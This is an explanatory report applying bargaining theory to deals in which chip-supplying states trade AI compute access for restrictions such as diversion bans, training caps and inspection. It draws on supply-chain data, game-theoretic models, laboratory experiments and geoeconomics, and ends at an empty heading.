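# Bargaining between compute-rich and compute-poor states over AI restrictions

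## The parties, the chips and the restrictions

Advanced AI chips are the processors that companies and governments use to train and run artificial intelligence models. A handful of states control the supply of these chips, and many other states want more than they can get. The states in control can therefore offer access to chips in return for limits on how the buyer develops or uses AI. Bargaining theory, the part of game theory that deals with how parties divide the gains from an agreement, is one way to work out when such a trade suits both sides and whether they will stick to it.

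*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. The *supplier* is the compute-rich state in a deal, which can grant or deny access to advanced chips. The *recipient* is the compute-poor state, which wants access and faces demands in return. A *restriction* is a limit that the recipient accepts on developing, using or passing on AI or chips. Companies do most of the buying and selling, but governments set the terms, mainly through the export licences firms need to ship controlled chips abroad.

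### Why chips can be controlled

Trained AI models, and the data and code behind them, are files. Anyone who obtains them can copy them for almost nothing, so they are hard to keep from others for long, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases its case for governing AI through hardware on this difference, and names four properties that make this approach practical. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. One chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs some 100 megawatts for the chips alone. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them. Computing power is quantifiable, so a treaty or licence can specify an amount. The fourth property is that very few firms can produce the chips.

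That concentration matters most in a bargain because it determines who can refuse. The research group Epoch AI describes the supply chain in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). The largest designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Nvidia accounted for about half of the roughly 20 million chips that these five had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Most designers have their chips made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that is the most expensive component of a finished chip. All of these manufacturers depend on specialised equipment. The most complex is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which etches features smaller than a virus onto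 silicon and is built only by ASML, in the Netherlands.

No single state controls the whole chip supply chain, and American power over it depends partly on allies. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules frequently. It and several allies also control exports of lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, the part of a chip that does the arithmetic. These upstream controls matter a good deal to a bargain over finished chips, because without them a recipient that disliked the supplier's terms could buy the equipment and start making its own chips.

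Chips also become outdated. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) trained on it. A state that receives one big shipment can run models on it for years, but it will probably lose the ability to train frontier models fairly soon unless the supplier keeps sending newer chips.

### Who has compute

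AI computing power is usually measured in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of one H100, Nvidia's flagship chip of 2022. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, put the world total at 17.1 million and found that it had grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the United States' share of AI compute since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. All other states share the remaining 18% or so. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records in October 2026.

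China's share is smaller when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Google alone held about a quarter. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71%, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by Epoch AI's count. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The smuggled chips may be a large omission. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute in the country, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

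Training of the largest models is even more lopsided. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch AI's database of notable models, with data to August 2026, and found that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used in frontier training. Rich countries can be compute-poor too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, long-standing powers in traditional supercomputing, had come to play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

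A state's bargaining position depends on how much compute it can use and on whether it controls a step in the supply chain that others cannot bypass. The United States is strong on both counts. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands each control a crucial step but are among the states that share that last 18% of compute. China has more compute than any state except the United States and has its own chip industry, though Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. China therefore buys chips when Washington is willing to sell them, and could become a rival supplier to other states.

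Some states host a good deal of compute but control none of the steps in producing it. The Gulf monarchies are the best-known case. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Winter-Levy (2024) described the capital and energy that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates bring to AI and their wish to become major players. Microsoft has built data centres in the Emirates. But no Gulf firm designs or fabricates leading AI chips, or makes the memory or the lithography machines. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divided the AI supply chain into 137 elements across 14 layers and recorded where each country's firms take part. American and Chinese firms appear in most or all layers. Firms from many Gulf jurisdictions appear in few elements, often in just one or two layers. If a Gulf state's chip supply is cut off, it controls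 no chokepoint in the supply chain that it could use to retaliate.

Hosting a data centre still gives a state some control over it, since the state's police can enter the building and international law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory. But international law also recognises a state's authority over its own companies abroad, and American companies run much of the world's compute outside America. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who operates 775 data centre projects, built or planned, outside the United States. US companies ran 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Chinese companies ran 5% by value. These figures are rough because the data end in 2024, public sources on China are thin, and the researchers could not identify the operators of projects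 worth 36% of the total. Legal authority over an operator also does not guarantee control, since the operator has to cooperate and the host government may object. Even so, the chips on a recipient's territory may be run by a company that is subject to US authority.

A state is a supplier in a bargain if it can stop another state from getting chips. The Gulf states are therefore recipients, however many chips they host, and so are Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that these three Southeast Asian countries and Singapore faced tighter American limits in November 2026.

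### Control, diffusion and leverage

A supplier does not have to bargain. Winter-Levy interviewed company staff, officials and analysts in the United States, the Gulf and India, and sorted American opinion on AI exports into three strategies, but admitted the groupings were crude.

Under a strategy of *control*, the United States sells chips only to a small group of close allies: Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, probably Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and perhaps a few other democracies. India, Turkey, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are excluded. Supporters worry that a host government could steal a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or seize the data centre, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also argue that the race between America and China already tempts both to skimp on safety, and that a third or fourth competitor would make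 this worse.

A strategy of *diffusion* means selling widely and quickly. Customers who build on American technology find it costly to switch, so the early seller keeps them. Those Washington turns away look elsewhere. Saudi Arabia, for example, facing limits on buying American chips, put $400 million into Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer. Advocates of diffusion also point to American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign space industries grow.

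Much of this disagreement is about timing. People who expect AI to transform the balance of power within a few years tend to think restrictions are worthwhile even if they delay rivals only briefly, while those who expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, see lost sales and little benefit.

A bargain over AI restrictions belongs to a strategy of *leverage*, in which Washington negotiates country by country and makes access to chips conditional on concessions. Under strict control, it has nothing to discuss with the excluded states, and under diffusion it exports chips without asking for much in return.

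Advocates of using chips as leverage disagree about what to ask for. Lennart Heim and Cullen O'Keefe, who both helped write *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, want only AI-related terms, and O'Keefe would tailor them narrowly to catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems. Others would trade chips for military basing rights, votes at the United Nations, distance from Huawei or a peace agreement between Saudi Arabia and Israel. Most of those concessions have nothing to do with AI, but they compete with AI restrictions because a recipient will concede only so much for chips. A supplier that obtains basing rights has less room to insist on safety testing.

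Winter-Levy also reported practical problems with these negotiations. They are slow, and Emirati sources said Chinese officials had cited the delays over Microsoft's partnership with G42, the leading Emirati technology company, as proof that America was an unreliable partner. Country-by-country quotas invite comparison, and one industry source called them a "trustometer". The supplier also has to judge its own strength correctly, because it could give away a strategic technology for little in return or ask for so much that the recipient may turn to China.

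### What a supplier can ask for

The AI-related demands fall into six broad kinds.

| Restriction | What the recipient agrees to | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| No resale or diversion | Chips, and remote use of them, stay with permitted users | The supplier |
| No military use | Armed forces and weapons programmes stay off the chips | Mainly the supplier |
| Limits on training size | No training run above a set amount of compute | Both, but it also preserves the supplier's lead |
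| Safety testing and reporting | Developers test powerful models and report incidents | Both |
| Inspection | Outsiders may check chips, sites or workloads | Whoever benefits from the rule under inspection |
| Halt to frontier development | No training of models beyond the current frontier | Both if the supplier halts too, otherwise mainly the supplier |

The amount of chip access a supplier must offer depends partly on whom the restriction protects, as shown in the right-hand column. If it protects only the supplier, the recipient gains nothing from the restriction itself, so chip access has to make up for the whole burden of complying. The recipient has some reason to want a restriction even without the chips when it also lowers a danger the recipient faces, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that spreads across borders.

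A ban on diversion is the clearest case of a demand that serves only the supplier. It is meant to keep chips from the supplier's rivals, and the recipient gives up a middleman's profit, which can be considerable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares the two countries' customs records for the same years. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. A ban that covers only shipments also misses rental, since a Chinese company can use a chip in another country without importing it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026)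 reports that the United States acted against this practice in November 2026.

A ban on military use is harder to write, because a model trained for civilian work may serve an army just as well. It also covers less than it appears to, because some specialised military systems need little compute, and Sastry and colleagues concede that controls on large clusters will not deal with them.

Limits on training size can serve two purposes. If the worst dangers come from the largest models, a cap reduces a risk to everyone. It also keeps the recipient's models smaller than the supplier's, and the recipient cannot easily tell which purpose the supplier cares about. Sastry and colleagues discuss two ways of enforcing a cap. Manufacturers could limit the connections between chips, so that nobody can join enough of them for a very large run. Or a large run could require the consent of several parties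 before it starts. Under either method, the cap gradually becomes less restrictive, because algorithms improve and the same amount of compute can train a more capable model each year.

The demands usually called safety measures serve different interests. Heim and O'Keefe's list, as Winter-Levy reports it, includes reporting AI incidents, protecting model weights from theft, setting up a national AI safety institute, checking the identity of data centre customers and keeping a register of chips. Incident reports help anyone who might be harmed by a future incident. Customer checks and chip registers can catch dangerous uses of compute, but they also help enforce the ban on diversion, so a recipient could fairly see them as a service to the supplier.

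Inspection is useful only for the rules it supports, and it is risky because an inspector who can see what a data centre is doing may also learn commercial or military secrets. Less intrusive methods are available for some purposes. Location verification shows where a chip is, which helps detect diversion, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. Checking a cap on training requires learning at least a little about the workload, and Sastry and colleagues discuss forms of monitoring that would keep the rest private.

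A halt to frontier development is the most demanding restriction for a recipient, and its value depends on whether the supplier also stops. If both stop, each gives up some progress but is safer from whatever the next generation of models might do. If only the recipient stops, it remains exposed to the supplier's models and also loses its chance of catching up. The same treaty wording can therefore serve as a joint safety measure or make the supplier's lead permanent.

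## When a deal is worth signing for both sides

A trade of chips for restrictions is worth signing only if it leaves both states better off than they would be without it. Suppose access to chips is worth $10 billion to the recipient and the restriction costs it $4 billion. The restriction is worth $5 billion to the supplier, and supplying the chips costs it $2 billion. The recipient gains $6 billion and the supplier gains $3 billion, so the deal is worth $9 billion in total.

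Either state can also pay the other as part of this swap. A payment doesn't change the total gain, only how the states split it, and many splits would leave both better off. Bargaining theory calculates the split from what each side wants, what it has without a deal and how much it minds delay. Before that, economists thought for years that the outcome depended on "bargaining ability", which they never defined precisely.

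### Nash's solution

The first such calculation came from the mathematician John Nash in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), who counted trade between two states among the cases it covered. Nash assumed that both parties are rational and equally skilled, and that each knows exactly what the other wants. He then set conditions for a solution:

- No other available deal would make both parties better off.
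- Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs.
- A solution stays the solution if some of the deals that the parties would have passed over become unavailable.

The choice of units for each party's payoff also makes no difference. Only one outcome satisfies all of this, and it is the deal with the largest value of

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

where u₁ is the recipient's payoff from the deal and u₂ the supplier's. The *disagreement payoffs*, d₁ and d₂, are what each receives while no deal is in force.

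The rule is simpler when the parties can pay each other. Their gains then add up to a fixed *surplus*, which is the total value of the deal minus both disagreement payoffs. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. Suppose that during the talks the recipient can use weaker chips from elsewhere, worth 3 to it, while the supplier gets nothing until there is a deal. If the deal is worth 9 in total, the surplus is 9 − 3 = 6. Each side gains 3, so the recipient ends up with 6 and the supplier with 3. The plain swap already provides these amounts, so neither side has to pay the other.

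Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other's welfare without its consent. That is a strong assumption for AI, since an accident with one state's models could hurt a state that signed nothing. The simplest remedy is to include such dangers in the disagreement payoffs, which lowers the payoff of any state facing a danger that the deal would remove.

### Patience

Nash's rule gives the result of the talks but doesn't describe how they proceed. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled them as two parties taking turns to make offers. One party proposes a split, and the other either accepts, which ends the talks, or refuses and makes a counter-offer one round later. The talks can go on forever, but each party values a payoff one round from now at only δ times the same payoff today, where δ is that party's discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A more patient party has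 a higher δ.

Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey of the field, show how to solve the model. Each side should offer the other just enough to make refusal pointless. Let x be the share the recipient keeps when it makes the offer, and y the share the supplier keeps when the supplier makes it. The supplier will accept 1 − x if that is as good as waiting one round and getting y, so 1 − x = δ₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = δ₁x. Together the two equations give

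x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

The recipient proposes this split and the supplier accepts at once. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the side that proposes first gets about 53%. This advantage disappears as the rounds get shorter, and equally patient parties then split the value evenly. If their patience differs, the recipient's share approaches ρ₂/(ρ₁ + ρ₂), where ρ₁ is the recipient's discount rate and ρ₂ is the supplier's. For example, a recipient with a rate of 10% a year gets a third of the value when the supplier's rate is 5%. In the example above, that is 3 out of 9, assuming neither side receives anything during the talks.

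How patient each government is in a chip negotiation depends largely on what it believes about AI. A recipient that expects AI to advance quickly loses a lot from each month without chips. A supplier that expects dangerous models soon is also in a hurry, because it wants the restriction in force before they arrive.

The exact shares are less reliable than the general result that patience helps. If each party loses a fixed amount per round, instead of a fraction of the payoff, the party that loses less gets all or nearly all of the value, however small the difference. The model also no longer predicts a single split when three parties must all agree. If they are reasonably patient, any split can be an equilibrium, meaning no party could do better by changing only its own strategy. This makes it hard to predict chip deals that need Dutch or Taiwanese consent as well as American.

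### Fallbacks during the talks and after them

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle in each round becomes small. That pressure can come from impatience or from fear that talks will break down, and the right disagreement payoff depends on which it is. The payoff is what the parties receive while talks continue if they are impatient, or what they would receive after a breakdown if they fear one.

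An *outside option* is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good, and it has a different effect. Suppose the recipient gets nothing during the talks but could leave at any time and sign a deal worth 3 with another supplier. Two equally patient parties would otherwise get 4.5 each. The recipient's threat to leave is not credible, because it would be giving up 4.5 for 3, so it still gets 4.5. If the outside option is worth 5, the threat is credible. The supplier then has to offer 5, but it has no reason to offer more and keeps the remaining 4. If the option is worth more than 9, the supplier cannot match it without ending up worse off than with no deal, so the two sides do not sign.

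| Recipient's fallback | Recipient gets | Supplier gets | Payment on top of the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, available during the talks | 6 | 3 | None |
| 3, available only by leaving | 4.5 | 4.5 | Recipient pays 1.5 |
| 5, available during the talks | 7 | 2 | Supplier pays 1 |
| 5, available only by leaving | 5 | 4 | Recipient pays 1 |
| Above 9, available only by leaving | The fallback | 0 | No deal |

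The less patient a recipient is, the less an outside option has to be worth before it improves the recipient's deal. An option worth 4 helps an impatient recipient that would otherwise get 3, but not a patient one that would get 4.5 anyway.

The same rival supplier can provide either kind of fallback. If a Gulf state can run Huawei chips worth 3 to it while it negotiates with Washington, the chips count towards its disagreement payoff and it gets 6. If Washington credibly refuses to negotiate with any state that buys from Huawei, buying the chips ends the talks. They are then only an outside option, and the state gets 4.5. Washington gains 1.5 from the refusal, even if the state never intended to choose Huawei.

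Talks may also end for reasons neither side controls, such as an election or a war. If such events end talks at a rate of λ a year and both parties discount at a rate of ρ a year, a payoff that starts after the breakdown counts for λ/(λ + ρ) of its value in the disagreement payoff. When both rates are 10%, a fallback of 3 counts as 1.5. The recipient then gets 5.25, between the 4.5 it would get if the fallback were a pure outside option and the 6 it would get if it could use the fallback throughout the talks.

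These results assume that a party can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, which gives the other side a last chance to keep it in the talks. If a party can instead leave as soon as its own offer is refused, it can make that offer an ultimatum. There are then several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in only some of them. Binmore and colleagues stress in their survey how sensitive the result is to such apparently small changes in the rules.

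### What people do in the laboratory

Economists had often used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. In the example, this mistake would give a recipient with an outside option of 5 a payoff of 7 instead of 5. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared both predictions with how people actually bargained. The rule that an option matters only if the bargainer would otherwise leave predicted the results well compared with the conventional method.

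A later experiment had less clear results. In *Reference points in sequential bargaining*, Brekke, Ciccone and colleagues recruited 264 students in Oslo in 2021 and 2022 and gave about half of them outside options. Pairs of students divided 80 units, which shrank by 10% after every round without agreement. Each outside option was worth 20 or 60 units and shrank at the same rate. Only the player responding to an offer could leave and take their option, and the other player then got nothing.

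When both players had an option of 20, the theory predicts that the responder gets 47% of the pie, and responders averaged 47 to 48%. When the responder had an option of 60, the theory predicts 75%, and the averages were between 70 and 75%. Both predictions fit well, although treating the options as disagreement payoffs would also predict a roughly even split when both are 20. The theory did badly when the proposer had 60 and the responder had 20. It predicts about 25% for responders in this weak position, but they averaged 52% when the researchers assigned options at random and 42% when players earned them in a decoding task.

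Players also left too often. Responders took their outside option in 26% of matches with random options and 41% with earned ones, and each exit wasted at least a quarter of the money available. A state that has worked for years on its own alternative may be similarly quick to use it, though students dividing small sums are weak evidence about governments.

The other half of the students had worthless outside options but contributed different amounts to the pie. Responders who had earned and contributed a quarter of it received 34% on average, and even those who contributed three quarters got slightly less than half. Standard theory predicts the same split in both cases, because the contributions had no value elsewhere. A recipient that has built power stations for American data centres may therefore feel entitled to better terms, but there is little reason in these results to expect it will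 get them.

Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, also found that people make too little use of a strong position. Their subjects earned their disagreement payoffs, the amounts they would get without a deal. About a quarter of the time, one side's disagreement payoff was more than half the total, so an equal split would have left that side worse off than no agreement. Even so, the subjects responded less to their bargaining position than theory predicts. If diplomats behave the same way, a better fallback will improve a state's terms, but by less than the theory predicts.

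### When money is better than a restriction

Now suppose the restriction costs the recipient 6 instead of 4. The restricted deal is worth 7 in total, which is still better than no deal. But the supplier could also sell the chips for money without any restriction. Access is worth 10 and supplying it costs 2, so that sale is worth 8. With disagreement payoffs of 3 for the recipient and 0 for the supplier, Nash's solution to the restricted deal gives them 5 and 2. An unrestricted sale at a price of 4.5 gives them 5.5 and 2.5, so both states prefer to drop the restriction.

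If the restriction's burden on the recipient is the original 4, the restricted deal is worth 9 and is better than the sale. The supplier gives up a payment of 4.5 for a restriction it values at 5, so it gains 0.5. The recipient saves the 4.5 and accepts the burden of 4, so it also gains 0.5.

Wagner (1988), in *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence*, makes the general argument that economic dependence alone does not produce political influence. For a state to gain influence, trading economic benefits for political concessions has to leave both sides better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone. Wagner was replying to Albert Hirschman, who wrote in 1945, and later Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had argued that when two states trade and one needs the trade more, the other gains political power over it.

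In the example, suppose that the recipient can no longer get weaker chips elsewhere, so its disagreement payoff falls from 3 to 0. The price of an unrestricted sale rises from 4.5 to 6, because the recipient would now be worse off without a deal. But the supplier still does better to take the higher price than to ask for a restriction that lowers the recipient's payoff by 6 and is worth 5 to the supplier, since the unrestricted sale is worth 8 to the two sides together and the restricted deal is worth 7. Dependence lets the supplier charge more, but it leads to a restriction only where the supplier gains more from the restriction than the recipient loses.

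Hirschman's main case was German trade with eastern Europe in the 1930s. Some readers noticed that Germany paid more than world prices for the region's exports and concluded that this was how it gained influence. Hirschman accepted that such hidden subsidies could buy influence but denied that they were necessary. On Wagner's argument, some compensation of this kind is necessary. In a chip deal, the compensation would be a lower price than the recipient would have paid without the restriction. Wagner also notes that a large state cannot use trade for political influence if it sets its tariffs to get the most from that trade.

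This argument depends on money being a good substitute for the restriction. Nash gave an example of trade without money, in which two people, Bill and Jack, swap belongings. In the solution, Bill gives up a ball that is worth 2 to him and only 1 to Jack, as part of a trade for more valuable things. If they had money, Bill would keep the ball and pay Jack in cash, and their total gain would rise from 17 to 18. Similarly, if the recipient cannot pay in money, or the supplier cannot accept it, they may agree on a restriction that harms the recipient more than it benefits the supplier.

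Chip deals may well have this problem, because the money mostly goes to companies while governments set the terms. Wagner warns that governments and markets can value trade very differently. Suppose the supplier's government values a dollar paid to its chip firms at 50 cents. It would want a payment of 10 to give up a restriction worth 5 to it, but the recipient would pay at most 6 to escape the restriction. The restriction therefore stays in the deal, even though removing it is worth more to the recipient than keeping it is worth to the supplier. With these numbers, that can happen whenever the government values the payment at less than five-sixths of its amount.

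The restricted deal can also be better than the sale when the restriction protects both sides. If complying costs the recipient 6 but the added safety is worth 2 to it, its net cost is 4, as in the original example.

### Whether more compute makes a recipient safer

The comparison with an unrestricted sale also assumed that the extra chips do no harm. A supplier might worry that they would help the recipient build dangerous AI faster, but it might also hope that a recipient with plenty of compute would spend more of it on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects this choice.

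In the model, rival developers each buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, and more safety lowers the risk of a disaster that hurts everyone. If a developer spends x units of compute on performance and y units on safety, the results are

performance: p = B × x^β

safety: s = A × y^α ÷ p^θ

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 3 means a three in four chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with compute. The crucial number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

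For identical developers, more expensive compute makes the world safer only if θ is greater than α/β. This is because doubling the compute spent on both tasks multiplies s, the odds of avoiding disaster, by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both one half, the odds fall by 29% when θ is 2 and rise by 19% when θ is one half. So cheaper compute improves safety unless better performance makes safety much harder to achieve. Jensen and colleagues suggest that θ might be low for self-driving cars, because customers are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe.

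Subsidising compute for only one developer is closer to a deal between two states, but the results are more complicated. In one set of calculations, one developer was twice as productive as the other, and a subsidy halved the price of compute for whoever received it. With a low θ, subsidising the stronger developer was worse for safety than subsidising the weaker one, because a wider gap pushed the weaker one to cut corners. With a fairly high θ, subsidising the stronger developer was best, since it faced less pressure and could put more into safety. With a very high θ, subsidising neither was best. A state with less skilled AI developers resembles the weaker developer, so giving it cheap chips looks most defensible when θ is low.

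Favouring the more cautious side doesn't always help either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and the cautious developer's rival greatly underestimates how hard safety is, subsidising the cautious developer's compute makes everyone safer. If their estimates differ only slightly, subsidising the cautious developer can be worse than subsidising its rival. If caution instead means fearing a disaster more, it is often better to subsidise the less cautious developer, because the more cautious one will not sacrifice as much safety to keep up.

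Very large subsidies, by contrast, can make compute so cheap for one developer that its rivals can no longer compete. That developer can then spend heavily on safety, and the risk of disaster approaches zero. This does not by itself justify concentrating compute in a single state, because the result assumes a fixed prize, so that a developer far ahead gains nothing from better performance. Governments want more capable AI for medicine, industry and war even without a rival, and Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the result would not strictly hold in that case.

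The model has other limitations. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically at many chosen parameter values instead of proving them. In the model, developers choose once, all at the same time, and cannot drop out. Much less research exists on how compute improves safety than on how it improves performance, so nobody has a good estimate of θ.

Even so, the model affects the choice between selling chips with and without a restriction. In the earlier case where the restriction costs 6, if θ is high enough for an unrestricted sale to create a risk that lowers the sale's value to each state by 1, that sale is worth 6 in total instead of 8. If the restriction prevents that risk, the restricted deal is still worth 7 and becomes the better choice for both. Jensen and colleagues did not model such a deal, but they propose one for future work, in which developers who commit to a level of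 safety get a discount on compute.

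## What a threat to cut off chips can extract

A supplier can offer chips that the recipient does not have yet, or threaten to stop selling chips that the recipient already buys. A recipient that accepts the offer ends up better off than before, while one that gives in to the threat ends up worse off, and gives in only because losing the chips would be worse still. The supplier has to follow through on an offer if the recipient agrees, and on a threat if the recipient refuses.

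In the earlier example, the recipient has no other source of chips. Suppose it already buys them at a price of 6. Access is worth 10 to the recipient and costs the supplier 2 to provide, so each side gains 4. The supplier now threatens to stop selling unless the recipient also accepts a restriction that would leave the recipient worse off by 4 and the supplier better off by 5. If the recipient believes the threat, it has just enough reason to agree. Agreeing cuts its gain from 4 to 0 and raises the supplier's from 4 to 9.

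But the recipient could reply with a counter-offer. The supplier would lose its own 4 by ending the trade, so it has a reason to settle too. Under Nash's solution, the recipient accepts the restriction, the price falls from 6 to 1.5, and each side gets 4.5. The threat has then extracted nothing, because the recipient is slightly better off than before. To get the full 9, the supplier has to make a final offer and convince the recipient that it will not consider a counter-offer.

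Withdrawing chips can also do more damage than refusing to supply them in the first place. Suppose the recipient's 10 of value is what remains after it spends 3 on data centres and power lines. Before it builds, it would lose 4 if the supplier refused. Once it has built, it has spent the 3 whether or not it keeps access, so it would lose 7 if cut off, and the supplier can demand more. But a halt in sales hurts slowly, because the recipient keeps the chips it has already bought, whereas a supplier can end rented access to a data centre overnight.

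### The participation constraint

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model the limit on such demands. Their supplier is a "hegemon", a state that can coordinate threats by many of its firms and make take-it-or-leave-it offers to foreign ones. A foreign firm accepts an offer only if

V(accept) ≥ V(refuse)

where V(accept) is what the firm earns after doing everything the hegemon asks, and V(refuse) is what it earns otherwise. This is the *participation constraint*. The highest cost that the hegemon can impose before the firm refuses is its "Micro-Power" over that firm. In the chip example, Micro-Power is 4 before the recipient builds its data centres and 7 afterwards.

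In the main version of the model, a firm that refuses the hegemon's demands keeps all its existing trade. The hegemon still has power over such firms because they benefit from its threats. Firms receive goods or loans before they pay, and could keep them without paying. A supplier protects itself by permanently cutting off any firm that cheats it, so it offers only as much credit as the firm would repay to keep the relationship.

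Suppose a firm would gain 6 by defaulting on a loan and lose 4 in future business with the lender. The lender will not make a loan that large. The firm also buys machinery on credit, where it would gain 1 by not paying and lose 5 in future business. If a hegemon gets the lender and the machinery seller to drop any firm that cheats either of them, a firm that cheats both gains 7 and loses 9. The lender can now safely make the full loan, and the hegemon can ask for something in return. Clayton and colleagues explain China's Belt and Road lending this way. A developing country that defaults on a Chinese loan also risks its supply of Chinese manufactured goods, so it can borrow more, and Beijing can ask for political concessions.

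An extension of the model adds the threat to cut off any firm that refuses, which is closer to a chip embargo. Joint threats are especially powerful here when the inputs can replace one another. Suppose a recipient gains 10 from buying AI chips and would lose only 1 if cut off from either Nvidia or AMD alone, because it could buy from the other. Threatening the two cutoffs separately could extract concessions worth at most 2 in total, but threatening to cut off both together could extract 10. Clayton and colleagues make the same point about natural gas, where a state that controls one variety has little power compared with a state that controls them all. They prove that the hegemon never does worse by combining every threat it can make. For chips, the most powerful combination would include Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, which requires suppliers to coordinate.

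The model also supports Wagner's argument that a supplier will often prefer money to a restriction. If a firm's behaviour affects nobody else and prices are fixed, the hegemon takes everything in money. It demands a change in behaviour only when that behaviour has wider effects, such as helping a hostile army. But targets in the model cannot make counter-offers, so it gives only an upper limit on what the hegemon can demand from a recipient that can bargain.

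### Measuring dependence

*National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (Hirschman, 1945) set out the view of dependence that Wagner disputed. On this view, a country is dependent if it gains a lot from a trading relationship and would find it slow and painful to replace. Trade with Germany made up a large part of some eastern European countries' total trade but a very small part of Germany's, so an interruption would have hurt those countries far more.

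Clayton and colleagues suggest estimating the cost of such an interruption from trade data. Under the standard production function they propose, a buyer with a fixed budget that loses its main supplier can produce only

(1 − ω)^(α/(σ − 1))

of its former output. Here α is the share of its budget that it spends on the product, ω is the supplier's share of that spending, and σ, which is greater than 1, measures how easily other sellers' products can replace the supplier's. Suppose an AI industry spends half its budget on chips and buys 90% of them from American firms. If σ is 3, a cut-off reduces its output by 44%. If σ is 6, because other chips are better substitutes, the loss is 21%. If σ is 3 but only half the chips are American, it is 16%. A recipient can therefore reduce its dependence a good deal by buying some of its chips elsewhere, even if it still prefers American ones.

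### Threatening firms or their government

The United States could stop a sale of Dutch lithography machines to China by pressuring either ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) compares these two approaches for a country whose firms buy from both the hegemon and its rival.

Suppose such a country has two industries. The first earns 6 from American chips and uses nothing else. The second earns 2 from American chips and 5 from Huawei equipment. Washington wants every firm in the second industry to abandon Huawei. The equipment is more useful when more firms adopt it, so if firms began to abandon it, its value to the industry would fall from 5 to 3.

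If Washington threatens each firm separately, it can demand a payment of 6 from the first industry. Firms in the second industry have only 2 to lose, so they will remove at most two thirds of their Huawei equipment. If Washington threatens the government instead, the country has 8 to lose and would lose only 5 by abandoning Huawei completely, so Washington can demand that and a payment of 3. Washington then receives 3 less in payments than if it had threatened the firms, but it gets the last third of the equipment removed. This is worthwhile if it values complete removal at more than 9.

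Threatening firms works better when the second industry depends more on American chips. If that industry earned 4 from the chips, its firms would all abandon Huawei, because each would give up equipment worth only 3 once the others had left. Washington could then collect 7 in payments from the two industries, but only 5 from the government, which would count the full loss of 5 from abandoning Huawei.

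Whether to pressure companies or their government depends partly on the demand. A supplier can ask one data centre company to check its customers, but a national cap on training also applies to companies that buy no American chips, so the supplier needs the government to impose it. The comparison also leaves out a government's ability to prepare for pressure on its firms, which *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* studies.

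### Why rivals resist

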